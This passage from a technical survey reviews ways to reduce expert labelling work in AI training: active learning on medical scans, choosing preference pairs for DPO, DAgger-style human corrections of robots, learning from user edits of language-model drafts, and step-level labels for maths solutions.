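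Most of the audit will confirm labels that were already right, so it does little to train the model directly. But the six errors may share a feature, such as a drainage tube, in which case the developer can search the pool for similar scans. As with a control sample, the expert should label the items without seeing the model's answers.

An audit also corrects for bias in the chosen labels. The share of the 1,000 uncertain scans that show an effusion can't be used to estimate how common effusions are in the hospital, and the model's accuracy on those scans will understate its overall accuracy. Combining the results from both groups in proportion to the groups' sizes gives fair estimates of the effusion rate and the model's accuracy.

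### Why many developers don't bother

Attenberg and Provost argued in *Inactive Learning?* (2011) that practical difficulties had kept active learning out of most real projects. Rare categories are one example. If one scan in 10,000 shows a certain disease, the first model was probably trained without a single case, so there is no reason to expect it to be uncertain about the scans that show the disease. Asking people to search for examples can work better than asking them to label the items the model selects.

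Choosing a selection method is also difficult. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) describe a "validation paradox" in which a developer would have to pay for the labels several times over to find out which method saves the most labels on a new task. Developers therefore have to rely on tests from other tasks, which can be misleading if the comparisons are weak.

Most of a three-dimensional medical scan is background, so random patches often contain nothing to outline. Lüth and colleagues built a better random baseline that ensures a set share of the patches contains an organ or tumour, as a person could by skimming the scan. They then trained more than 7,500 models on four collections of scans. Every active learning method beat plain random selection, but none reliably beat the improved baseline. The best active learning method, which used entropy, probably also required the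 most work, because its patches contained more tissue to outline. Studies that measure annotation by volume, counting tissue and background alike, don't account for this extra work.

*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026), the same group's reply to its own negative result, changes the entropy method in two ways. The new version spreads two-thirds of its choices evenly over the types of tissue that the model predicts, so that large organs don't crowd out small tumours. It also adds random noise to the scores, with less noise in later rounds, so that the first batches don't consist of near-identical patches. Across 24 combinations of dataset, budget and patch size, this was the only active method that generally beat the improved random baselines. It also worked on four new datasets with all settings fixed in advance, which is good evidence that the researchers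 hadn't just tuned it to their benchmark. They estimated annotation effort from the amount of tissue in the patches rather than by timing annotators.

People who use active learning tend to be satisfied with it. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 specialists in language technology and collected details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful and active learning effective in 67%, and respondents from 28 of the 33 would use it again. The most common complaints were unsuitable tools, setup overhead and poor model performance. These ratings probably overstate the method's benefits, because the researchers personally invited 601 people who had written papers about it. A project's success also doesn't prove that active learning reduced the annotation work,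 since the project might have done as well with randomly chosen items.

### Selection with pretrained language models

A language model has already learned a great deal from its original training text, so careful selection might add less. Results are mixed. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports a benefit when a teacher model generates training examples for a smaller student. Random selection needed 33–100% more examples than the best selection methods to reach the same performance. Methods designed to pick varied examples did little better than random selection. The savings might be smaller with human experts, who, unlike a teacher model, may slow down on hard items.

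For preference comparisons, the system has to choose which two answers to show. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active with random selection for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The active method picked the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then the pairs of answers whose implicit scores from the model differed most. It had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long.

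The active method's clearest benefit was stability. When the researchers trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection sometimes badly damaged its general abilities. With one of the AI judges, its benchmark scores fell by an average of 9.55 points with random pairs and rose by 0.06 with active selection. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. Oh and colleagues used only AI judges and tested models with no more than about 7 billion parameters.

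*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found large gains from a different set of choices. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge scored them. The researchers used these pairs to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

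| Pair shown to the judge | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be good, one likely to be bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

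For fine-tuning, asking about the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random. Pairs with a large expected gap were better than random ones, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat 60,000 random pairs. The active method in the test by Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps, but all its answers came from a single model, so there were probably fewer large gaps to find.

The last row of the table makes these gains less relevant to expert labour, because nobody judged those pairs. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and fine-tuning on the pairs worked at least as well as any other method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the contrast between the two answers, and an expert adds little by confirming an easily predicted preference. But this assumption worked badly for the reward model, and it would be risky in a specialist field where the larger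 model's answer may be fluent and wrong.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, asking about near-ties. It aims to learn a reward model from few labels, and near-ties are the hardest comparisons to predict. The table offers little support for this even with reward models, since the most uncertain pairs were no better than random ones by the researchers' own threshold for a meaningful difference. Near-ties may also take people the longest to judge and cause the most disagreement between them.

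Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs by their expected effect on the final model. They generate many answers per prompt and calculate which comparisons would best estimate the parameters that matter most for the quality of that model's answers. They prove upper and lower bounds showing that this calculation captures how the choice of pairs affects the trained model. In tests on movie reviews and on conversations with an assistant, the method needed fewer labels than common selection rules. The method chooses all the pairs before labeling begins, so experts can work through a single batch without waiting for the model to retrain.

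Few of these tests involved human judgments. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection on simulated control tasks, mostly with artificial labels that always favoured the behaviour with the higher reward. When the researchers used real preferences from crowdworkers instead, no active method beat its random counterpart. Disagreement between the crowdworkers may have hidden any benefit from active selection, because the researchers had designed their own method for a single annotator and none of the methods learned the crowd's preferences well.

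## Correcting a robot while it acts

A robot affects what an expert sees even without active learning, because each of its movements determines the situation it faces next. If it drops a sleeve while folding a shirt, it has to continue from there, and a robot trained only on neat demonstrations may never have seen a dropped sleeve. People can supply the missing examples by labeling the situations the robot gets into, or by taking control when it goes wrong, which is called an intervention.

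### How small errors add up

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. A person performs the task many times, usually by remote control. Supervised learning then trains a policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, to predict what the person did in each state. A state describes the situation at one moment, for example through camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.

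Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the kinds of states that the expert visited. If errors had no after-effects, the robot would make εT of them on average. But a wrong action can lead to a state that no demonstration covers, where the error rate may be much higher than ε. In the worst case, every later action is wrong too. A single error can then spoil up to T steps, and the robot has T chances to make it, so the expected number of wrong steps can grow in proportion to

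ε · T².

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which allows for every step to be wrong. That is somewhat pessimistic. A robot that never recovers from its first error would take about 37 wrong steps on average, compared with one if errors didn't affect later steps.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

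1. The developer trains a policy on demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task using this policy.
3. The expert labels every state the robot visited with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds the labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and returns to step 2.

Under DAgger's assumptions, the expected number of wrong steps grows in proportion to ε · T, which is 1 in the example. Doubling the task's length doubles ε · T but quadruples the bound for behaviour cloning.

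One assumption is that mistakes can be repaired quickly. If a wrong action adds at most u wrong steps even when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the bound is u · ε · T. With u = 5, the example gives 5 wrong steps. If the robot drops a glass, no later action can help, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again ε · T². The ε in DAgger's bound is also harder to keep small, because it covers the messy states that the robot reaches by itself as well as the tidy ones in the demonstrations. The proof also needs more rounds as T grows, whereas the recent robot studies described below ran between two and ten.

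Step 3 is direct annotation, since the expert names the right action in each state without repairing what the robot did. The better bound therefore comes from labelling the states the robot reaches. Correction is one way to get these labels, and it is often more convenient than direct annotation.

### Who decides when the person steps in

Labelling every state takes a lot of work, and people find it hard to name the right action without controlling the robot and seeing the result. HG-DAgger (short for "human-gated DAgger"), a 2019 variant, lets them take control instead. A person watches the robot, takes over when it seems about to fail, and hands control back once it has recovered. Only the person's actions go into the training data. However, the person has to watch constantly, which makes it hard to supervise several robots, and has to guess when the robot can cope again.

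In other variants, the robot asks for help. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the supervisor's, and it switches control to the supervisor whenever the prediction crosses a threshold. Control can then flip back and forth every few moments. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, proposed a measure of supervisor burden that includes the cost of these switches:

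B = L · C + D.

The supervisor's burden is C × L + D, where C is the expected number of switches per attempt, in either direction, L is the delay per switch, measured in actions, and D is the expected number of actions the supervisor takes. A supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20L + 20. One who takes over twice for ten actions each has a burden of 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40, even though both supervisors take 20 actions.

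LazyDAgger makes interventions fewer and longer. It uses the same kind of prediction to call the supervisor, but once the supervisor is in control, it compares their actions with the ones the robot would have chosen. It returns control to the robot only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from constantly switching back and forth. During training, LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the supervisor's actions, so that the data covers more states near those where the robot needed help.

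In three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger switched control between the robot and its supervisor 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger, an average reduction of 60%. The supervisor in these simulations was another program, so the results show how often control switched but not how people would cope with the switching. A person supervised the physical test, in which a robot had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The table gives totals for ten attempts with each method.

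| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 | 8 |
| Switches of control | 53 | 21 |
| Actions by the supervisor | 34 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed nine more actions but 32 fewer switches, so its total burden was lower if a switch took longer than 0.28 of an action. That is almost certain for a person who has to stop other work and look at the scene. But in two of the three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger's burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in one task and 7.6 in the other. The robot didn't learn during the fabric test, so the test shows that longer interventions got the fabric folded, but not that they made better training data.

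*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changed the conditions for asking, so that the robot calls for help when a state is either novel or risky. To measure novelty, it trains several policies and checks how much their proposed actions differ, much as query by committee does with labels. To measure risk, it estimates the probability that the robot will fail to reach its goal from the current state. For example, a robot that feeds someone may have seen a spoon close to a mouth hundreds of times, so the state isn't novel, but it is still risky because a small error could make the robot fail.

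The supervisor sets a budget, such as asking for help in 5% of time steps, and ThriftyDAgger places each threshold at the 95th percentile of the values it has seen so far. Because meeting either condition triggers a request, the robot could ask for help at up to about twice the budgeted rate. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the participants' performance on the concentration task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%.

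A robot that asks for help can still be confidently wrong, just as a classifier can. Both of LazyDAgger's failures in the fabric test happened because the robot didn't ask when it should have. Human supervisors can catch such errors only if they are watching, and the burden formula leaves out watching time. That omission makes little difference when the robot decides when to ask for help, but with human-gated methods, watching can take up most of the supervisor's day.

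### Corrections against more demonstrations

A developer who already has some demonstrations has to decide whether to collect corrections or more demonstrations next. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same policy, give them the same amount of human time, and run enough trials to tell the results apart. Recent studies meet these conditions to varying degrees.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, compared the methods using equal numbers of human-recorded video frames. Their robot had to take a hanger off a rack, put a shirt on it and hang it up again, and they tested each policy in 60 trials. Ordinary HG-DAgger-style corrections beat extra demonstrations. A new type of correction beat both, and it needed at most half as much human-recorded data as extra demonstrations.

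In the new type of correction, the operator moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current step, which ends the attempt. Moving back undoes progress, so it would count as a mistake under strict imitation of experts, but it teaches the robot to try again. If each try succeeds half the time and the robot can always get back to a good starting position, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three tries (1 − 0.5³). Demonstrations rarely teach robots to recover. In a sample from DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, only 3.7% of episodes contained a recovery.

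Matching by frames still favours corrections somewhat, because Hu and colleagues added the robot's unaided successes to the training data without counting them as human data, although someone had to watch those attempts. Their final policy hung the shirt in 78% of trials after five hours of data, which they contrast with an earlier system's 75% after about 89 hours. The two systems came from different laboratories and used different robots, so the comparison within Hu and colleagues' own study is much stronger evidence.

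In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with additional demonstrations, using equal numbers of episodes. Their robot has two arms and two hands with 20 joints each, and it learned to handle a marker pen. For each task, they started with 200 demonstrations and then added either more demonstrations or two rounds of 50 corrections. They tested each policy in 20 trials. Corrections gave higher success rates at both 250 and 300 total episodes on all four tasks where corrections were possible.

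The largest reported gain was on passing the marker from one hand to the other, where success rose from 2 of 20 trials (10%) to 13 (65%) after the first 50 corrections and to 14 (70%) after the next 50. The first increase is very unlikely to be luck, but the second is a single additional success and could be chance.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 corrections took 3.9 hours of an operator's time, including resetting the scene and watching the robot, while 100 demonstrations took 2.0 hours. An operator could therefore have recorded about 195 demonstrations in the time it took to collect the 100 corrections. A test over equal hours would compare the corrected policy with one trained on about 395 demonstrations instead of 300. The researchers stopped at 300 for three of the four tasks, so their results show that a correction improves a policy more than a demonstration does, but not that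 an hour of corrections improves it more than an hour of demonstrations.

Corrections also had diminishing returns. When the researchers kept correcting the handover task for as long as their full method took (9.7 hours of data collection), the success rate reached only about 75%. The full method followed the first 100 corrections with reinforcement learning, in which the robot practised by itself and the operator only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. After 150 practice episodes, or about 1.8 hours of operator time, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials, though that result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%.

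*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports clothes-folding results for demonstrations and corrections from separate experiments, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. With demonstrations alone, success rose from 34% at 30 hours to 84% at 120 hours, then levelled off at 82% at 160 hours. In the other experiment, three rounds of corrections raised success from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%.

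The corrections started from a different policy, trained on 18,695 demonstrations across ten sub-tasks. Its 58% was well below the level where extra demonstrations had stopped helping, so more folding demonstrations might have closed much of the gap. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and their main text gives neither the hours spent on corrections nor the number of trials. They argue that the failures remaining at the 120-hour plateau began in states that only the robot reached, which more expert demonstrations could not cover. The 93% result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

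Each sub-task received at least 5% of the new corrections, and most of the rest went to the sub-tasks with the highest failure rates. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from allocating the data better, which a developer could also do with demonstrations.

### Hours of watching

Corrections are appealing for very delicate tasks because the operator can skip the parts that the robot already does well. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to fold a cardboard box. A policy trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks never succeeded. After ten more hours of box-folding demonstrations, which operators recorded under strict instructions to work in the same way, it succeeded 24% of the time. It seemed to have learned the overall task but struggled with the small adjustments.

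The researchers then ran two correction rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours each, which improved the robot's average progress. Human control made up about 30% of the data in the first round and 15% in the second. Over both rounds, the operator controlled the robot for only about half an hour but had to pay attention for two to three hours. Allshire and colleagues expected that more demonstrations would also have helped, but judged them too expensive to collect for every delicate task. They did not train a policy on an extra two or three hours of demonstrations, so the study does not show whether corrections worked better than more demonstrations would have.

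An AI model can take over some of the work of watching robots. In *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model monitors the robots, starts automatic recoveries and calls a person when these don't work. In one 14-minute session with four robots, human control made up 11% of the robots' combined time, or about six minutes. Training on data from such sessions raised average success on four tasks from 24% to 78%, with 20 trials per task. The data included the robots' own successes as well as human help, and the study did not compare this training with training on extra demonstrations.

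In one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. That is a clear improvement, but with only seven episodes, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about 40%. Rarer takeovers would also lower labor costs because one person could look after more robots, whereas recording a demonstration hardly gets faster as the robot improves.

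### When people correct, and how precisely

Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that people step in when the robot is about to make a mistake and stay out otherwise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this assumption with 60 people. Each person watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed plans.

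The robot planned to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied how it moved. Some participants saw direct movements, some "legible" movements that exaggerated the direction of the target, and some misleading movements that started towards the wrong hole.

| | Weak robot (25% planned successes) | Competent robot (75%) |
|---|---|---|
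| Planned failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Time before correcting, direct movements | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Share of the path left when correcting, direct movements | 5% | 14% |

The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and so correct it too late and too rarely, but the opposite happened. They suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt until it had almost failed. Tiredness could also explain the result, since the weak robot needed three times as many corrections. But people missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second, which is evidence against this explanation.

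Late corrections are a problem for training because they begin after the robot has already made an error. The marker-pen system partly solves this by storing the last five seconds of the robot's movements, so the operator can return the robot to a point before the error and start the correction there. Before the operator takes over, the system also shows them how their hand position differs from the robot's. Without this step, the robot's hand would jerk at the takeover, and the recording would begin with the operator lining up their fingers, which the robot might learn to imitate.

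An unnecessary correction wastes effort but still shows the robot a good way to finish, whereas a missed correction labels a failure as a success if the learner treats uncorrected behavior as correct. People missed about five of the 48 planned failures in a session with the weak robot, the stage when a developer depends most on corrections.

The results also make takeover rates harder to use as a measure of progress. As a robot improves, its supervisors may become stricter and step in for flaws they would once have ignored, so the rate can fall more slowly than the robot's errors. This is less of a problem when an AI monitor applies the same instructions in every round.

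Precision was harder to predict than timing. Wang and colleagues compared the physical effort behind each correction with how close it brought the shape to the right position and angle. More effort went with more precision in every group, but only weakly, so a hard push is poor evidence that the person got the robot exactly where they wanted it. This is a reason to be cautious about Jeon and colleagues' richer interpretation of corrections, which treats the exact size of a push as informative.

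Legible movements did not significantly change how accurately people judged whether to step in. With only ten people in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The analysis of timing and precision also treated every correction as independent, even though each person made many, so those results are less certain than their p-values imply.

### Why demonstrations still come first

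In every correction experiment above where a physical robot kept learning, the starting policy could already do part of the task. If a robot can't pick up the box, the operator has to take over at once and perform the whole task, which is effectively a demonstration with a delay at the start. The low mental workload in the drone study also depended on the drones being able to win most episodes unaided.

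The starting policy doesn't have to be good for corrections to help. The marker handover policy began at 10% success and gained more from its first 50 corrections than from anything else the researchers tried. The robot seems to need only enough skill to reach the difficult part of the task. Reinforcement learning required a better starting policy. Zhu and colleagues found that it did little for policies that succeeded less than about 20% of the time and helped consistently above about 50%, though they did not study the range in between. These results suggest starting with demonstrations, then adding corrections, and introducing unsupervised practice once the robot usually succeeds.

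Demonstrations also remain part of the training data after corrections begin. Corrections cluster around failures, so a policy trained on them alone can get worse at steps it used to do well. All four 2026 studies mixed old and new data. Zhu and colleagues drew half of each training batch from new corrections, and Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of corrected and demonstrated trajectories. In the box-folding study, 80% of the data came from earlier rounds, 10% from new interventions and 10% from the rest of the new episodes.

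The box-folding team found that training on interventions alone worked worse, partly because operators had happened to record the demonstrations inside a white-walled enclosure and the corrections outside it. A policy could therefore learn to associate recovery movements with the open background rather than with a misplaced flap. Recording whole episodes outside the enclosure weakened this association, because the robot's ordinary movements then appeared against the same background.

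Some tasks don't allow this kind of correction. When the robot turned a marker between its fingers, the system could return the fingers to an earlier position but not the marker, so the operator had no sensible point to take over from. Demonstrations brought the task to 50% success, and the robot learned the rest through practice.

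## Editing, ranking and writing language model answers

Language models, like robots, can learn from demonstrations and corrections. Chatbot developers have also relied heavily on preference comparisons, because people can often rank answers they would struggle to write.

OpenAI combined demonstrations and comparisons in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

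1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

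A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on data from about 40 contractors wrote answers that people preferred to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Nobody edited answers in this procedure, although an edit can provide both a text to imitate and a preference for the edited answer over the original.

### What one comparison can teach

A reward model has to turn people's choices into scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a popular way to do this, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

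exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the formula that Jeon and colleagues used for human choices, limited to two options and a fixed level of reliability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

A comparison of two answers has only two possible results, so it gives the learner at most one bit of information. If the learner was already 90% sure which answer would win, it gives at most 0.47 bits on average. Results are harder to predict when the answers are similar, but this is partly because people choose between them almost at random, so the results reveal little about the scores. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons but at most about 18.5 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from the others.

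An edit can carry much more information. Someone who changes one word of a 60-word answer to one of 1,000 plausible alternatives has picked one of 60,000 possible edits, which is about 16 bits. This too is an upper limit, since a choice between "slightly" and "mildly" reveals almost nothing about what makes a good report.

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model itself to minimise

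−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a fixed copy of the model from before training. The number β controls how strongly the method keeps π close to π₀.

The formula comes from a known result about the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to π₀. For that policy, the reward of an answer equals β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's, so the language model's probabilities can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

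Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer y⁺ up and that of the rejected answer y⁻ down, with more weight on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.39 once y⁺ has become ten times as probable and y⁻ a tenth as probable. The loss depends only on how probable one answer is relative to the other, so training can reduce it while making both less probable. This is a particular risk with edits, where the two texts are nearly the same.

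### Three signals in one edit

In the earlier X-ray example, a radiologist changes "Small right pleural effusion. Heart size normal" to "Small left pleural effusion. Heart mildly enlarged". Misra and colleagues point out that this one edit provides a target text, a preference pair and a cost. The cost is the number of changes divided by the length of the draft, here 3/7 or about 0.43 if we count words. Each signal leads to a different way of training:

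- Supervised fine-tuning maximises the average of log π(y′ | x), where y′ is the edited text.
- Preference learning uses the DPO loss, with y′ as the preferred answer and the draft y as the rejected one.
- Cost learning first trains a function f to predict the edit cost c, by minimising the average of (f(x, y) − c)². Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with a low average value of f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where the second term penalises moving away from the original model.

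The number of changed words is the crudest of the three signals. Changing "right" to "left" counts the same as changing "small" to "minor", though only the first could stop a doctor from draining the wrong side of the chest. The count also leaves out the time spent reading. For *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024), researchers instead timed four accounting experts from when they received an answer until they submitted the edited version.

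To compare the three methods, Misra and colleagues had to assume something about how people edit. Their main assumption is a "balance equation":

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who sees the draft y turns it into y′. The ideal policy π* keeps the expected edit cost low without moving too far from π₀. If π* is three times as likely to write version B as version A, users who see A change it to B three times as often as users who see B change it to A. Users can therefore make a text worse, but they improve it more often. Misra and colleagues show that pairs of drafts and edits then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a lower expected edit cost in place of a higher reward. This justifies using DPO on edits.

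They also assume that users produce the best possible answer with probability at least γ, whatever the draft, so editing brings the distribution of texts closer to the ideal. If the distance starts at 0.5, users with γ = 0.8 reduce it to 0.1 or less, but users with γ = 0.1 may leave it at 0.45. γ has a similar role to α in coactive learning.

### What the theorems predict

The first theorem covers supervised fine-tuning. After on the order of log(|Π| / δ) / ε² edits, the trained policy's distance from the ideal is at most ε plus a remainder. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. The remainder is at most proportional to (1 − γ) times the original policy's distance from the ideal. More data can't remove it, because the model learns to imitate whatever users leave in the text. Fine-tuning therefore works poorly if users fix little and the original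 model is far from ideal.

DPO has no such remainder. In the second theorem, the number of edits DPO needs is proportional to a coverage coefficient, which is large when the data rarely includes the answers that would distinguish a good policy from a bad one. If every draft and edit is short and formal, for example, the pairs can't show whether users would like something longer and friendlier. The bound also contains the factor 1 / σ′(−V)², where σ′ is the slope of σ and V limits how far the candidate policies can be from the original. This factor is about 90 for V = 2 and nearly 500 million for V = 10, so the theorem gives a poor estimate of how many edits a real project needs.

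The third theorem covers cost learning, which doesn't require either assumption about users. But the original model must write good answers often enough, and the cost function must be simple, such as a weighted sum of a few features. Otherwise, learning to predict the cost takes too many edits.

All three theorems measure a policy's success by how little people edit its answers, so they offer no protection against undercorrection. An error that every user overlooks does not count against the policy, which can keep making it and still be considered ideal.

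### Strong and weak users

In the experiments, one language model drafted summaries and emails, and another simulated the user. The simulated user had a hidden list of preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief", for each type of source document. A strong user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a weak user edited it to satisfy only some of the preferences, chosen at random.

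Misra and colleagues trained models on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had each model write 200 new texts for a strong user. They did not test cost learning because it was hard to implement. The table shows the average edit cost, so lower is better. A value above 1 means the user made more changes than the draft had words.

| Training method | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
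|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

(The last method uses the edit costs of the new texts to learn which of the trained models to rely on.)

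Fine-tuning on summaries worked much worse with weak users than with strong ones, as the first theorem predicts, though the weak-user result varied a lot between runs. The difference was small for emails. DPO did equally well with both kinds of user on emails, but on summaries from strong users it did worse than no training. The DPO models tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit, a failure the theorems don't cover, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before measuring the cost.

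No method was best in every column. Adding the losses gave by far the best summaries but hardly helped with emails from weak users. Switching between models was never the best. Misra and colleagues favour it because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but that gap was 0.159, almost the same as the 0.161 for adding the losses.

Misra and colleagues ran no human study. Their simulated weak users are easier to learn from than many real people, because they leave out different preferences each time, so every preference shows up in some of the edits. If real users consistently overlook missing findings, no number of their edits will teach the model to include them.

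### Putting a user's preferences into words

Misra and colleagues took their two tasks from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, who used edits without retraining the model. Their program, CIPHER, keeps a written record of what the user seems to like:

1. When a new document arrives, the program finds the most similar past documents.
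2. It looks up the preferences it recorded for them, and a language model combines these into one description.
3. The language model writes a draft that follows the description.
4. If the user changes the draft substantially, the language model infers a preference that would explain the changes, and the program records it. Otherwise, the program records the description it has just used.

With GPT-4 as the simulated user, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A version that knew the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER missed much of what the user wanted from summaries. One advantage of CIPHER is that users can read and correct its description of their preferences.

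GPT-4 stood in for a person, but oddly, it changed every draft it was asked to edit, even if the draft already satisfied the preference. The researchers therefore had it decide first whether any edit was necessary. They also asked three people to edit a mix of summaries. The participants left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preferences. But the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so this doesn't show whether the program can learn a real person's taste.

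### Marking the first wrong step

People can also show a model where it went wrong without rewriting its answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label each step of a model's solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Like other critiques, these labels are direct annotation.

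The researchers used labels only up to the first wrong step. They reasoned that without an answer key, someone who checks whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording where it occurs takes little extra work. For a solution with 11 steps, the position of the first mistake, or the absence of one, provides up to 3.6 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for a verdict of right or wrong.

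Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on step labels and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick the best of many solutions. On more than 200 newer exam questions in maths and science, the model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison isn't entirely fair. In a smaller experiment with identical solutions, the model trained on step labels again did better at every dataset size, though a large reward model, rather than people, supplied these labels.

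Step labels from experts are expensive, and researchers soon automated them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method in which a model continues the solution many times from each step. If the continuations often reach the correct answer, the step is labeled correct. The method requires problems with known answers, and it can mislabel a correct step that the model can't build on or a wrong step from which it recovers. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some recent work replaces human labels with formal verification tools, which check each step by strict logical rules.

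In some recent projects, people check only a sample of the automatic labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reviewed 450 step labels by hand and changed 46, or about 10%. The reviewers may have missed other errors, since they started from the automatic labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to answer questions using a search tool. Its researchers labelled 50 of a model's attempts and agreed with the automatic labels on 84% of the steps. A separate check against a frontier model found good agreement on final answers (κ = 0.82) but very little on reasoning steps (κ = 0.12), where the labeller has to judge whether a thought adds anything useful.

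### Repairing only the false segments

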